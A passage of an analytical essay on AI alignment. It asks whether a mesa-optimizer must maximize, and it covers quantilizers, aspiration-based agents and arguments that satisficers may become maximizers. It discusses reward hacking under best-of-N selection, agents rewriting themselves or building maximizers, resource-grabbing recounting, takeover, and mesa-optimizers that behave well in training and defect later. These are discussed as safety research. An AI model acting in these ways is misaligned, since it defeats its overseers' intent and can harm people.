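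His other example is a small network trained on a game with chests and keys. Going to the nearest key usually earns reward in training, so the network learns to follow the wall until it sees a key and then move toward it. It doesn't compare plans. But if it kept collecting keys where they were no longer useful, it would be competently pursuing the wrong thing, much like the agent that goes to red objects instead of doors. Barnett noted that the network does literally take a maximum in its last step, when it picks the action with the highest output. He didn't think this made it an optimizer, because the heuristics had already determined those outputs.

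Barnett preferred the existing term "malign generalization". It means that a system trained on one objective brings about something else when people deploy it, with results so bad that they would rather it had failed completely. The term doesn't refer to search, maximizing or goals.

A co-author of the 2019 paper replied in the comments that they cared most about the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion used to select it. They were happy to drop the claim that such systems are well described as optimizers. But they thought "malign generalization" left out too much, because the term doesn't refer to goals.

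Another commenter defended the concern about explicit search by imagining three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escape plans for one. The prison should guard against Bob almost as carefully as against Alice. On this view, a system that runs mostly on habit can still count as a mesa-optimizer because it sometimes searches. The same would hold if Bob stopped planning once he had a plan he thought good enough.

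In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski also argued for a definition that doesn't require explicit search. He distinguished mesa-searchers, which run an internal optimization algorithm, from mesa-controllers, which steer effectively toward an objective by any means. A mesa-controller might work like a thermostat or rely on memorized strategies. Demski argued that a mesa-controller is as concerning as an equally effective mesa-searcher because the consequences are the same.

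He also thought that "search" was too ambiguous to base a definition on. Methods range from brute-force search through a large space of strategies to a lookup table that stores an answer for each case. In between are searches with shortcuts, procedures that improve an answer in steps, and methods such as calculus that find a solution directly. For example, one can find the highest value of 10x − x² by setting its slope, 10 − 2x, to zero, which gives x = 5. This finds the exact maximum without comparing any candidates. Searching and maximizing can therefore each occur without the other.

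Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" seemed to cover any highly competent policy. Demski accepted the point and proposed excluding totally myopic systems, though he wasn't sure how to define myopia. For instance, a question-answering system whose goal is limited to its current answer isn't systematically steering the world toward any particular outcome.

Demski also considered a narrower criterion, that a system represent its objective explicitly. A network without such a representation might learn one harmful habit, but there would be little reason to expect its other mistakes to serve the same goal. If a network stores a goal and works out its actions from it, its mistakes could consistently serve that goal. A satisficing search meets this criterion if its test is a separate part of the network, but the key-seeking network probably doesn't meet it.

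In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues write that their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They consider it reasonable to assume that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Demski's mesa-controllers are a reason to doubt that it is necessary, and a satisficing search with a very low threshold is a reason to doubt that it is sufficient. If 90% of candidates pass the test, the threshold supplies only about 0.15 bits of optimization pressure, and the candidate generator determines almost everything the network does.

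The best defense of the search criterion is based on what training is likely to produce. On AXRP, Filan suggested to Hubinger that a lookup table behaving exactly like a dangerous mesa-optimizer would presumably be just as big a problem. Hubinger answered that training would be very unlikely to find one. The table would have to store what the search would have done in every situation, including ones that never came up in training. A search takes longer to produce each answer, but its description can be much shorter.

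Direct optimization searches for an answer to each new problem. Amortized optimization reuses what earlier optimization has found, either as stored answers or as learned patterns. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses both. Its neural network learns to imitate the results of a search, so it can suggest strong moves without looking ahead. The program then searches further from those suggestions.

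A system can be direct or amortized whether or not it maximizes. A network could learn to imitate either a maximizing search or a satisficing one, and on familiar problems it would choose much as that search does. On an unfamiliar problem, the imitator would have to rely on the patterns it had learned, while the search could evaluate options that nobody had considered before. This is some reason to single out networks that search, whether or not the search stops early.

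### Six systems under the three readings

The table sorts six systems by the three readings. It uses Demski's mesa-controllers for the view that search isn't required. The first five systems are assumed to be products of training and good at their tasks.

| System | Inclusive reading | Maximizing reading | Search not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive argmax over plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search that returns a provably shortest path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
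| Search that takes the first acceptable plan | Yes | No, unless the objective is itself pass/fail | Yes |
| Gradient steps run inside a network | Yes, if a fixed objective counts | No, unless the steps reach the optimum | Only if the network isn't totally myopic |
| Network of fixed heuristics | No | No | Yes |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |

A bottle cap doesn't count as an optimizer even on the broadest reading of the definition, because it doesn't respond to its surroundings in order to bring anything about. The inclusive and maximizing readings differ most clearly on a search that takes the first acceptable plan, which only the inclusive reading counts as an optimizer.

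The definition of a mesa-optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is best read as including systems that search without maximizing. This reading matches the definition's wording, the paper's examples and Hubinger's later explanation, and the paper introduces the optimal policy as an assumption rather than as part of the definition. So a network that searches for a plan and stops at one that is good enough is a mesa-optimizer. But that label doesn't show that the network will take extreme actions, because the paper's reason for expecting them is that the system is trying to maximize.

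Hubinger also said on AXRP that the definition doesn't necessarily cover every model he and his co-authors are concerned about. The key-seeking network may be one such model. It falls outside the definition because it doesn't search, but that doesn't make it safe.

### Objectives that are harmless to maximize

A different objection is that most functions are safe to optimize, so a network's objective matters more than whether the network qualifies as an optimizer. For example, a network might search for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)². The solutions are √2 and −√2, and finding one exactly is no more dangerous than finding it approximately. The transformers that fit a formula to examples are similar, since their objective concerns only how well the formula fits.

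Maximizing is more worrying when the objective scores options by their predicted effects on the world. Gaining resources or avoiding shutdown might then raise the score, but neither can do so if the objective is the function (x² − 2)².

Reserving the word "optimizer" for systems that pursue effects in the world would often exclude gradient descent, the standard example of an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues keep the broad definition and say that the optimizers of particular concern are those whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world.

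A satisficing search can belong to that group. A network that looks for the single best chess move affects only the game, but one that accepts the first plan predicted to keep a company profitable for ten years could affect many people. Its effects on them would depend on which plans its generator produces and which of those pass its test.

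## The case that good-enough search is safer

Satisficing search is arguably safer because it stops early, so it mostly finds ordinary plans and picks one of them. Searching a huge number of plans for the highest score is likely to end at a plan that the evaluator has badly misjudged. For one simple kind of satisficing, a short proof uses this reasoning to set an upper limit on expected harm.

### How a maximizing search finds its evaluator's mistakes

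One can treat an evaluator's score for a plan as the plan's real value plus an error. A search that picks the highest-scoring plan selects for both real value and errors in the plan's favor. The winner's error is usually modest when the search compares three plans, but among billions, a few will probably get scores far above their real value, and the search is most likely to pick one of those.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores market crashes. To use made-up numbers, suppose the system can choose among a million trading plans. Its evaluator predicts profits correctly but leaves out the damage a crash would do. Ten of the plans would crash the market, and those ten have the highest predicted profits.

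A maximizing search over all million plans returns one of those ten every time. Suppose a satisficing search uses the same evaluator but draws plans at random and accepts the first whose predicted profit reaches a threshold that 100,000 plans meet. It returns one of the ten once in 10,000 runs on average.

Improving the evaluator also helps the satisficing search more than the maximizing one. If engineers correct the evaluator's scores for nine of the ten dangerous plans, the satisficing search becomes about ten times less likely to cause a crash, while the maximizing search still returns the tenth plan.

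The argument applies only if the evaluator has to score plans nobody has checked. If it gave a 1 to three approved plans and a 0 to everything else, maximizing its score would be harmless. But the main reason people want a powerful search is to find plans they would not have thought of themselves, and they can't approve those in advance.

Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, has written several essays against building AI systems that look for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he argues that an agent's values can guide its search without being the thing it tries to maximize. Someone who wants to learn, for example, looks for a course that will teach them something, not the one that would best convince them they were learning, and would avoid a course they noticed worked that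 way. Turner concludes that such an agent's values don't have to withstand every plan that might exploit them. His argument concerns what directs the search, so it could hold for an agent that considers many plans as well as for one that stops early.

Recent work supports the premise that trained evaluators make their worst errors on unusual outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the reward model may be accurate only on answers the language model typically gives. When N is large, the winning answers can be far from typical, and their real quality suffers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number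 of candidates grew, selection increasingly favored those whose scores were too high.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studied what happens when developers train a language model against an imperfect judge. Such a judge can be right about typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones. The researchers tried to correct the judge with expert labels on two tasks, writing clinical notes and a test of sycophancy. Labeling the model's typical outputs left the problem in place, but labeling examples chosen to cover the models that training might produce reduced it.

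Stronger selection isn't always worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns. As selection gets stronger, real quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. Stopping early is most clearly an advantage in the last case, because selection past the peak lowers quality.

### Quantilizers and their guarantee

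Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, made the idea of mild selection precise in a paper presented in 2016. Her proposal, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution that assigns a probability to each available action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, preserving the relative probabilities of the actions in that fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. At q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer.

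Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Then

Q(a) = p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise.

(An action that straddles the boundary gets a probability between the two.) So the quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the utility function overlooks. Nobody has to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

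Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a),

where each sum runs over all actions. The last sum is the expected cost of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of ordinary behavior, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Each extra bit of optimization pressure doubles this limit.

MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep costs this low. The limit has to hold for every possible cost, including one that falls entirely on a single action, so a strategy can meet it only by keeping each action's probability at or below p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility under that cap by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows until the probabilities add up to 1.

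### Satisficing search as a quantilizer

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. For one kind of satisficing search, the two are the same. Suppose the generator draws candidates independently from the base distribution, and the search returns the first whose score reaches the threshold. Let q be the chance that a single draw passes. The search returns a particular passing action a if it draws a first, or if it draws one failure and then a, or two failures and then a, and so on. The probability is

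p(a) + (1 − q)p(a) + (1 − q)²p(a) + … = p(a)/q.

Actions below the threshold have no chance. This is exactly a quantilizer's distribution, so the same limit on expected cost applies.

The limit also follows from counting the candidates the search draws. A search with a pass rate of q draws 1/q candidates on average, so carrying out all of them, including those it rejects, would have an expected total cost of 1/q times the base cost. The search carries out only one, so its expected cost can't be higher than that total. The same reasoning applies to Simon's house seller if her offers are independent draws from one distribution. Even if she lowers her aspiration level as she goes, her expected cost is at most the average number of offers she considers times the expected cost of one offer.

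The same bound applies to a search that takes the best of n independent draws, with n in place of 1/q, so a small maximizing search also has a guarantee. The bound stops being useful when a maximizing search covers so many plans that it reaches the rarest and most misleading ones.

In the trading example, suppose a market crash costs $1 billion and the ten dangerous plans always pass. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises.

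| Plans that pass | q | Pressure | Chance of a crash | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.001% | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.01% | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 bits | 1% | $10 million |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 100% | $1 billion |

The expected cost equals the limit in every row because all the harmful plans are among those with the highest predicted profits. If the harmful plans were scattered evenly through the ranking, a higher threshold would not make a crash more likely.

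A designer who doesn't know where the harmful plans are can use the limit to choose a threshold. Suppose she knows only that the evaluator overstates the value of an ordinary plan by $10,000 on average. If 100,000 plans pass and their average predicted profit is $300,000, the overstatement among them is at most $100,000 on average, so the search earns at least $200,000 on average. If only 1,000 plans pass and their average predicted profit is $2 million, the overstatement could average $10 million, and the search could lose $8 million on average. The lower threshold has the better guarantee even though its plans look less profitable.

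*When to use quantilization* describes the original theorems as giving the best lower bound on true value. The approach requires an assumption about the evaluator's errors. A reasonable one, given in the post, is that people who write an objective may forget some possible failures but probably won't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

The equivalence has conditions. A satisficer fixes the score needed for acceptance and lets q vary, whereas a quantilizer does the reverse. Someone who sets a threshold without knowing how often candidates pass therefore doesn't know the limit on harm. The draws must also be independent. The proof doesn't cover the delivery van's generator, which proposed its routes in a fixed order, or Newell and Simon's equation solver, which built each step on the one before.

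MIRI also considers the objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do its work, since a maximizer would be very likely to reach the threshold. A quantilizer could do this only if its base distribution included building a maximizer. If people would do it one time in a billion, a 0.1-quantilizer would do it at most one time in 100 million.

### When ten times the base cost is too much

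The guarantee compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. A uniform distribution over all possible keystroke sequences would be a bad choice, because nearly all of them do nothing useful and there is no reason to think the few with high scores resemble anything a person would type.

The usual reply is to base the distribution on what people do. MIRI imagines a system for curing cancer that could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. If the distribution assigns this plan a very low probability, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if a badly written objective scores it highly.

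However, relying on human behavior makes the system less capable. If people would come up with an excellent treatment only once in a billion attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it at most once in 100 million. To make that choice likely, q would have to be around one in a billion, which would raise the limit on expected cost to a billion times the base cost. *Explained simply quantilizers* accepts losing some capability in exchange for more safety. How good this trade is depends on how rarely people would come up with the best plans.

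A second difficulty is that the limit weakens when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires six particular actions in a row, each of which the base distribution takes 10% of the time. Ordinary behavior would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If those actions happen to score highest at each step, a 0.1-quantilizer takes all six and always causes it. Each action is only ten times as likely as under the base distribution, but the full sequence is a million times as likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

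One reply is to quantilize once over complete plans. In the same example, a 0.1-quantilizer over six-step plans would cause the disaster at most once in 100,000 attempts. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so this soon takes too much computation.

Another reply assumes that each decision adds its own separate harm, so a tenfold limit on the harm from each decision is also a tenfold limit on the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this case to develop a version of quantilization for sequential decisions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions made in steps, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) The post gives a polynomial-time algorithm and concludes that quantilizing in this setting is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption is strong, though,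 because it rules out the six-step disaster, where no single action does any harm and all the harm comes from the combination.

The guarantee is also weak where ordinary behavior is already dangerous. Suppose 10% of the actions in a base distribution do $1 million of damage, another 10% do $1 million of good, and the rest do nothing. On average these actions are harmless, but their expected cost is $100,000 because the definition of cost doesn't subtract benefits. A 0.1-quantilizer may therefore have an expected cost of up to $1 million. If its utility function ranks the damaging actions highest, it will take one of them every time. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in cases like this, where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

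The only real reply to this objection is that a quantilizer belongs in settings where people would already be fairly comfortable with actions sampled directly from the base distribution. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk is tiny, but usually not if it is serious.

### Agents that aim at a target

Quantilizing over complete plans takes a lot of computation, which is one reason some researchers have looked for a different design. Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that develops agents with "aspirations" instead of objectives to maximize. In the simplest version, an aspiration is a number, and the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to it.

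This differs from Simon's aspiration level, which is a minimum. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* points out that an agent that has to reach at least a certain total can do so by maximizing. Maximizing usually doesn't work if the agent has to hit the total exactly.

The post's example is an agent shopping for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transportation, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving after the market closes. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Before acting, the agent works out the lowest and highest average number of apples that each choice allows:

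| Choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transportation | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Buy at the market, after arriving | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the aspiration is 3 apples and the agent takes public transportation. Three is halfway between 2 and 4, so if the agent gets to the market in time, its new aspiration is 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. It meets this by buying one pack or two with equal probability. Since it reaches the market two times out of three, it brings home 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples on average. At each step, the agent sets its new aspiration at the same relative position within the range of what is still possible.

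If no single action fits the aspiration, the agent chooses randomly between two. To get 1 apple on average, it can toss a coin to decide whether to stay at home, which yields no apples, or take public transportation to buy one pack, which yields 2 on average. The post proves that this method always hits the target in expectation if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

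An agent can hit a target on average and still behave dangerously. The post describes an agent that has to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could get the right average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The researchers avoid this by having the agent choose among the policies that meet its aspiration. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a quantity, but a great many hit a target between the extremes, so the agent can select one by general safety criteria, such as how much its actions change the environment or how unusual its behavior is.

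*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations, such as any mix of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. The agent never has to combine the quantities into one score, just as Simon's job seeker didn't need to weigh salary against climate. At each step, the algorithm moves the acceptable set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits inside an approximation of what is still achievable.

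Dima and colleagues prove that this fulfills any achievable aspiration in tasks where the agent can't return to an earlier state and knows how its actions work. Preparation time is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so the agent doesn't have to examine every policy. In numerical tests, the average preparation time also grew only in proportion to the number of quantities, as they had conjectured.

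Aiming for a target has been less successful with agents that have to learn how their environment works. *Aspiration based Q learning*, from a two-month internship under Heitzig, adapted two standard learning algorithms to do this. Preliminary results were promising in multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, but fell short elsewhere.

An aspiration-based agent provably reaches its target on the quantities it measures, but the proof doesn't limit harm that those quantities leave out. Protection against that harm has to come from the added safety criteria, which are much harder to prove anything about. A quantilizer, by contrast, has a guaranteed limit on unmeasured harm, relative to ordinary behavior, but isn't guaranteed to complete its task.

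### Designed rules and learned ones

The SatisfIA researchers assume that the agent's decision algorithm must be hard-coded rather than emerge from training. They want its basic properties to be known in advance and, ideally, provable. This rules out using a single large neural network as the whole agent, which is the kind of system in which a mesa-optimizer would arise.

The proof about quantilizers also depends on conditions that a designer would normally ensure: a base distribution she trusts, independent draws, and a value of q that she has either set or measured. If training happens to produce a satisficing search, nobody has ensured any of these. The network might generate each candidate by altering the last one, and its threshold might be so high that almost nothing passes.

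If the draws are independent, the bound still holds, but only relative to the network's own generator. If 90% of the generator's proposals pass the test, the expected harm from the plan the network carries out is at most about 1.1 times the expected harm from a typical proposal. This bound offers little safety if training has shaped the generator to propose plans that exploit a flawed objective. Researchers would have to find the generator inside the network and examine its proposals to tell whether the bound is reassuring.

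Engineers can also put a designed selection rule around a trained network. For instance, they can draw independent answers from a language model and accept the first that reaches a set score. They can measure the pass rate, and the guarantee applies with the model's usual answers as the base distribution. The guarantee limits how much harm the outer selection can add. If the model runs its own search before producing each answer, any harm from that search is already part of the base distribution's expected harm.

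## The case that good-enough search is no safer

The best-known argument that a good-enough threshold adds little safety is that an agent could meet the threshold by building another agent that maximizes. There are other arguments for the same conclusion, but "satisficer" refers to quite different kinds of agent across these arguments, so one that holds for one kind can fail for another.

### Three kinds of satisficer

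Let U be an agent's utility, which in this section is mostly the number of paperclips it makes, and let t be its threshold.

- A **threshold agent** accepts any action whose expected utility is at least t.
- A **capped maximizer** takes the action with the highest expected value of min(U, t), so extra utility beyond t is worth nothing to it.
- A **satisficing search** considers actions one at a time and takes the first whose score reaches t.

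Simon's house seller runs a satisficing search. A threshold agent is similar, but its definition specifies only which actions are acceptable, not which of them the agent takes.

The differences are clear in a bet from a comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The bet has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise yields none, so it yields 10 paperclips on average. The table compares it with some ordinary options when t is 9.

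| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected value with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 |
| The bet | 10 | almost 0 |

A threshold agent finds all four options acceptable, including the bet, which will almost certainly leave it with nothing. A capped maximizer values the enormous prize at only nine paperclips, so it turns down the bet and takes either of the certain options. An ordinary maximizer choosing between nine certain paperclips and the bet would take the bet.

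A satisficing search that scores options by expected paperclips takes whichever of the four it finds first. If it instead used Simon's cautious standard, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, it would reject both the bet and the 90% chance.

### Becoming a maximizer as an acceptable action

Armstrong's argument is about threshold agents. He set capped maximizers aside, reasoning that they are just maximizers with a bounded utility function.

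He compared two agents that have the same goal and face the same decisions. The maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So

E[U if a maximizer does the work] ≥ E[U if a satisficer does the work],

unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. Suppose a threshold agent has a plan that reaches t. If it rewrote itself as a maximizer and left the work to its new self, that would reach t as well, so the rewrite is also acceptable. The original plan may be complicated, whereas the rewrite may be easy for an agent that can edit its own code. Armstrong concluded that, without exceedingly good rules against such moves, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

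The inequality shows only that a satisficer would find it acceptable to rewrite itself as a maximizer, not that it would prefer to, which is less than the post's title suggests. One commenter asked why an agent that already expected to reach its threshold wouldn't be content to stay as it was. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not. His point about ease gives some reason to expect the rewrite, but only from an agent that tries easy plans first. The definition of a threshold agent doesn't specify the order in which it considers plans, so the point is about a satisficing search and its generator.

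Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which the rewrite is the only acceptable action. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold. Her expected total is therefore

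½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below 9. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

So she rewrites herself before the show begins. Armstrong liked the example enough to add a mention of it to his post.

The example relies on Sally taking the first acceptable offer, as a satisficing search does. For a threshold agent that had won the toss, taking the 9 and waiting for the 10 would both be acceptable, so it might do either. Sally also doesn't need to become a maximizer in general, because she would get the same expected total from a binding promise to refuse the 9, or from raising her aspiration level to 10 for the rest of the show. The example is good evidence that a satisficer may want to change its stopping rule, but weaker evidence that it will end up without one.

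### Replies to Armstrong

One reply was that Sally should choose a whole strategy before the toss instead of deciding each move as it comes. Some decision theories, called updateless, work this way. An updateless satisficer can adopt the strategy "refuse the 9" without rewriting itself. It then acts like a maximizer in this game, but it doesn't have to in others. If Sally's threshold were 8.5, both strategies would be acceptable, and she could choose between them by her usual rule. Armstrong thought that an updateless satisficer with limited computing power might still turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution, since it couldn't be sure of working out every strategy in advance.

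A second commenter objected to how Armstrong had set up the utility function. If being satisfied at 9 is part of what the agent wants, it values ten paperclips no more than nine. With her utility capped this way, Sally expects 8.5 whether or not she would hold out for the 10, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, and the two soon agreed that they were disagreeing only about terminology.

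In practice, though, a capped maximizer has a reason to avoid becoming, or relying on, an uncapped one. The commenter who proposed the bet pointed out that an uncapped maximizer would take the bet and so be a poor replacement for an agent that wanted to reliably get nine paperclips.

The agent could also build a maximizer instead of becoming one, which is the objection that MIRI considered. Other commenters worried that this maximizer might keep going after the agent was satisfied. A machine that copies itself and makes paperclips would be dangerous even if it were far from being a maximizer. But one commenter suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and could fail, while a modest request would be more likely to succeed.

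The discussion also raised the case of an agent with several needs, like Simon's organism that looks for food and then water. Maximizing one need could leave another unmet, which might seem to rule maximizers out. Armstrong replied that the needs can be combined. If the agent requires at least N₁ of one thing and N₂ of another, it can use the single score

min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and accept anything that scores at least 0. Suppose it needs 2 units of food and 3 of water. A plan that yields 5 and 3.5 scores min(3, 0.5) = 0.5 and passes. One that yields 9 and 2 scores −1 and fails. The threshold agent is back, with the original problem.

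The commenter who had raised the case accepted the formula but thought the number of needs still mattered. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, many of them connected. The more of them an agent has to satisfy, the harder it is to find a plan that meets every requirement but still ruins something nobody listed. This seems right, but the protection then comes mostly from the list of requirements, and very little from the threshold.

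### The choice among acceptable actions

In 2015 Armstrong revised his diagnosis and decided that the real problem with satisficers was that their behavior is undefined. Nothing in the definition limits a satisficer to the minimum needed to reach its goal, though people imagine it that way. In his example, an agent needs to make only one paperclip and can do so by pressing a button. The definition allows it to just press the button, but also to turn itself into a maximizer that presses the button, or to do something terrible to the rest of the world before pressing it.

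This objection is better than the original because it doesn't depend on self-modification or on what the agent would prefer. But it applies only partly to a satisficing search, which does have a rule for choosing among acceptable actions, namely to take the first one its generator proposes. If the generator proposes "press the button" before anything more elaborate, the agent presses the button. If the generator draws its proposals independently from a distribution of ordinary actions, the quantilizer bound limits how likely the agent is to do something terrible. A generator that starts with elaborate plans, or that nobody has examined, provides no such protection.

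In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong represented a satisficer as an agent that maximizes g(E[U]), where g is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Because g never decreases, a plan with higher expected utility never gets a lower value of g, so a satisficer may also choose whatever a maximizer would choose. To exclude that choice, g would have to decrease somewhere above the threshold.

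He gave an example of such an agent. Three actions produce utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, with each equally likely, and the agent must choose between the other two. The table compares a maximizer with one policy that reaches the target.

| Actions left | Maximizer takes | Successful policy takes |
|---|---|---|
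| 0 and 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 and 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 8.3 | 5 |

The successful policy takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three actions could produce them. A maximizer of any utility function over the actions follows a ranking, so it could not make all three choices. Changing any one of them moves the average by 5/3 or 10/3, which takes it out of range, so the agent would miss its target if it became a maximizer.

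This shows that a self-modifying agent doesn't necessarily become a maximizer, but the design has problems. If the utilities were 0, 4 and 11, an agent left with 0 and 4 could no longer get above 4, so it would want to commit to a policy beforehand. In the comments, Armstrong called the design highly unstable and said it would usually modify itself into something else very quickly.

The design also fails to exclude extreme plans. Suppose a drastic plan has a utility of 1,000. If the agent carries it out with a probability of 0.5% and otherwise does something worthless, its expected utility is 5, which meets the target. The SatisfIA researchers met the same difficulty with their agent that might cause an ice age half the time. A commenter suggested adding a permitted range for the variance. This would help here, because the mixture has a variance of 4,975, while a plan that reliably yields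 5 has a variance of 0. But the range would not exclude a drastic plan that reliably yielded 5.

### Making success more certain

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of advanced AI, that a capped maximizer might never stop working. It might otherwise seem the safest of the three designs, because it avoids the bet and has no use for a tenth paperclip.

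An AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips might make them, check them and be 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. If it reasons sensibly, it will never be completely sure, because its sensors or memory could be at fault. Stopping now has an expected value of 0.999. A recount might raise its confidence to 99.99%, and another to 99.999%. Each recount gains less than the last but still gains something, and the AI has nothing else to do. Bostrom, whose example is an AI "counting and recounting the paperclips", thought it might go on to build ever larger computers to look for obscure ways it could have failed, using up resources that people need.

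The argument holds only if the extra effort uses up nothing the AI cares about. Suppose each recount subtracts 0.00005 on the same scale. The first recount adds 0.0009 and the second 0.00009, so both are worthwhile. A third would add only 0.000009, so the AI stops after two. A deadline also helps. If the goal covers only paperclips made by midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can change whether it succeeded, though it might do a great deal beforehand.

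*Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill should make large investments in infrastructure less worthwhile. Bostrom himself made an exception for an AI with a special kind of motivation, or one whose goal penalizes plans with very wide effects. It is difficult to specify a penalty that covers every kind of effort, and an AI penalized for using electricity but not land still has a reason to use the land.

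Another way to stop the recounting is to let the AI finish once it is, say, 95% likely to have succeeded. John Danaher discusses this proposal in a commentary on Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. According to Danaher, Bostrom answers that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way that people would find natural. Armstrong later made the same objection. Danaher found it hard to decide how seriously to take such outlandish possibilities when the agent is far more capable than any that exists.

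Bostrom's main argument applies to capped maximizers, and Armstrong's two arguments apply to threshold agents. A satisficing search with a 95% threshold stops at the first plan that passes, and nothing then makes it recheck the result. If the threshold were 99.9999999%, however, the only plans that pass might be ones with an extraordinary amount of checking. The search's behavior therefore depends on its generator and its threshold, which in a trained network both come from training.

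### Good behavior that depends on a short search

Hubinger and colleagues describe how a limited search can make a network look safer than it is. They call a mesa-optimizer suboptimality aligned if it has the wrong objective but behaves well in training because of some error or limitation in how it pursues that objective. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed, so it cleans well. If it learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning.

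Another of their examples is more relevant to early stopping. A network can achieve its mesa-objective with a simple strategy that also does well on the base objective, or with a complicated one that doesn't. At first the network has found only the simple strategy, so it behaves well. Once it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy, it switches to that one.

Whether a satisficing search switches depends on its threshold. Suppose the simple strategy scores 80 on the mesa-objective, the complicated one scores 95, and the search always considers the simple one first. If the search runs out of time before any strategy meets the threshold, it returns the best one it has found.

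| Search | With little time | With plenty of time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | Simple | Complicated |
| Satisficing, threshold 75 | Simple | Simple |
| Satisficing, threshold 90 | Simple | Complicated |

All three networks behave identically when time is short. With more time, the maximizing network and the satisficing network with the high threshold change their behavior. The satisficing network with the threshold of 75 does not, because it stops at the simple strategy however much time it has. In this respect satisficing is safer than maximizing. Developers often let a model compute for longer on hard problems, and a search that has already met its threshold does not use the extra time.

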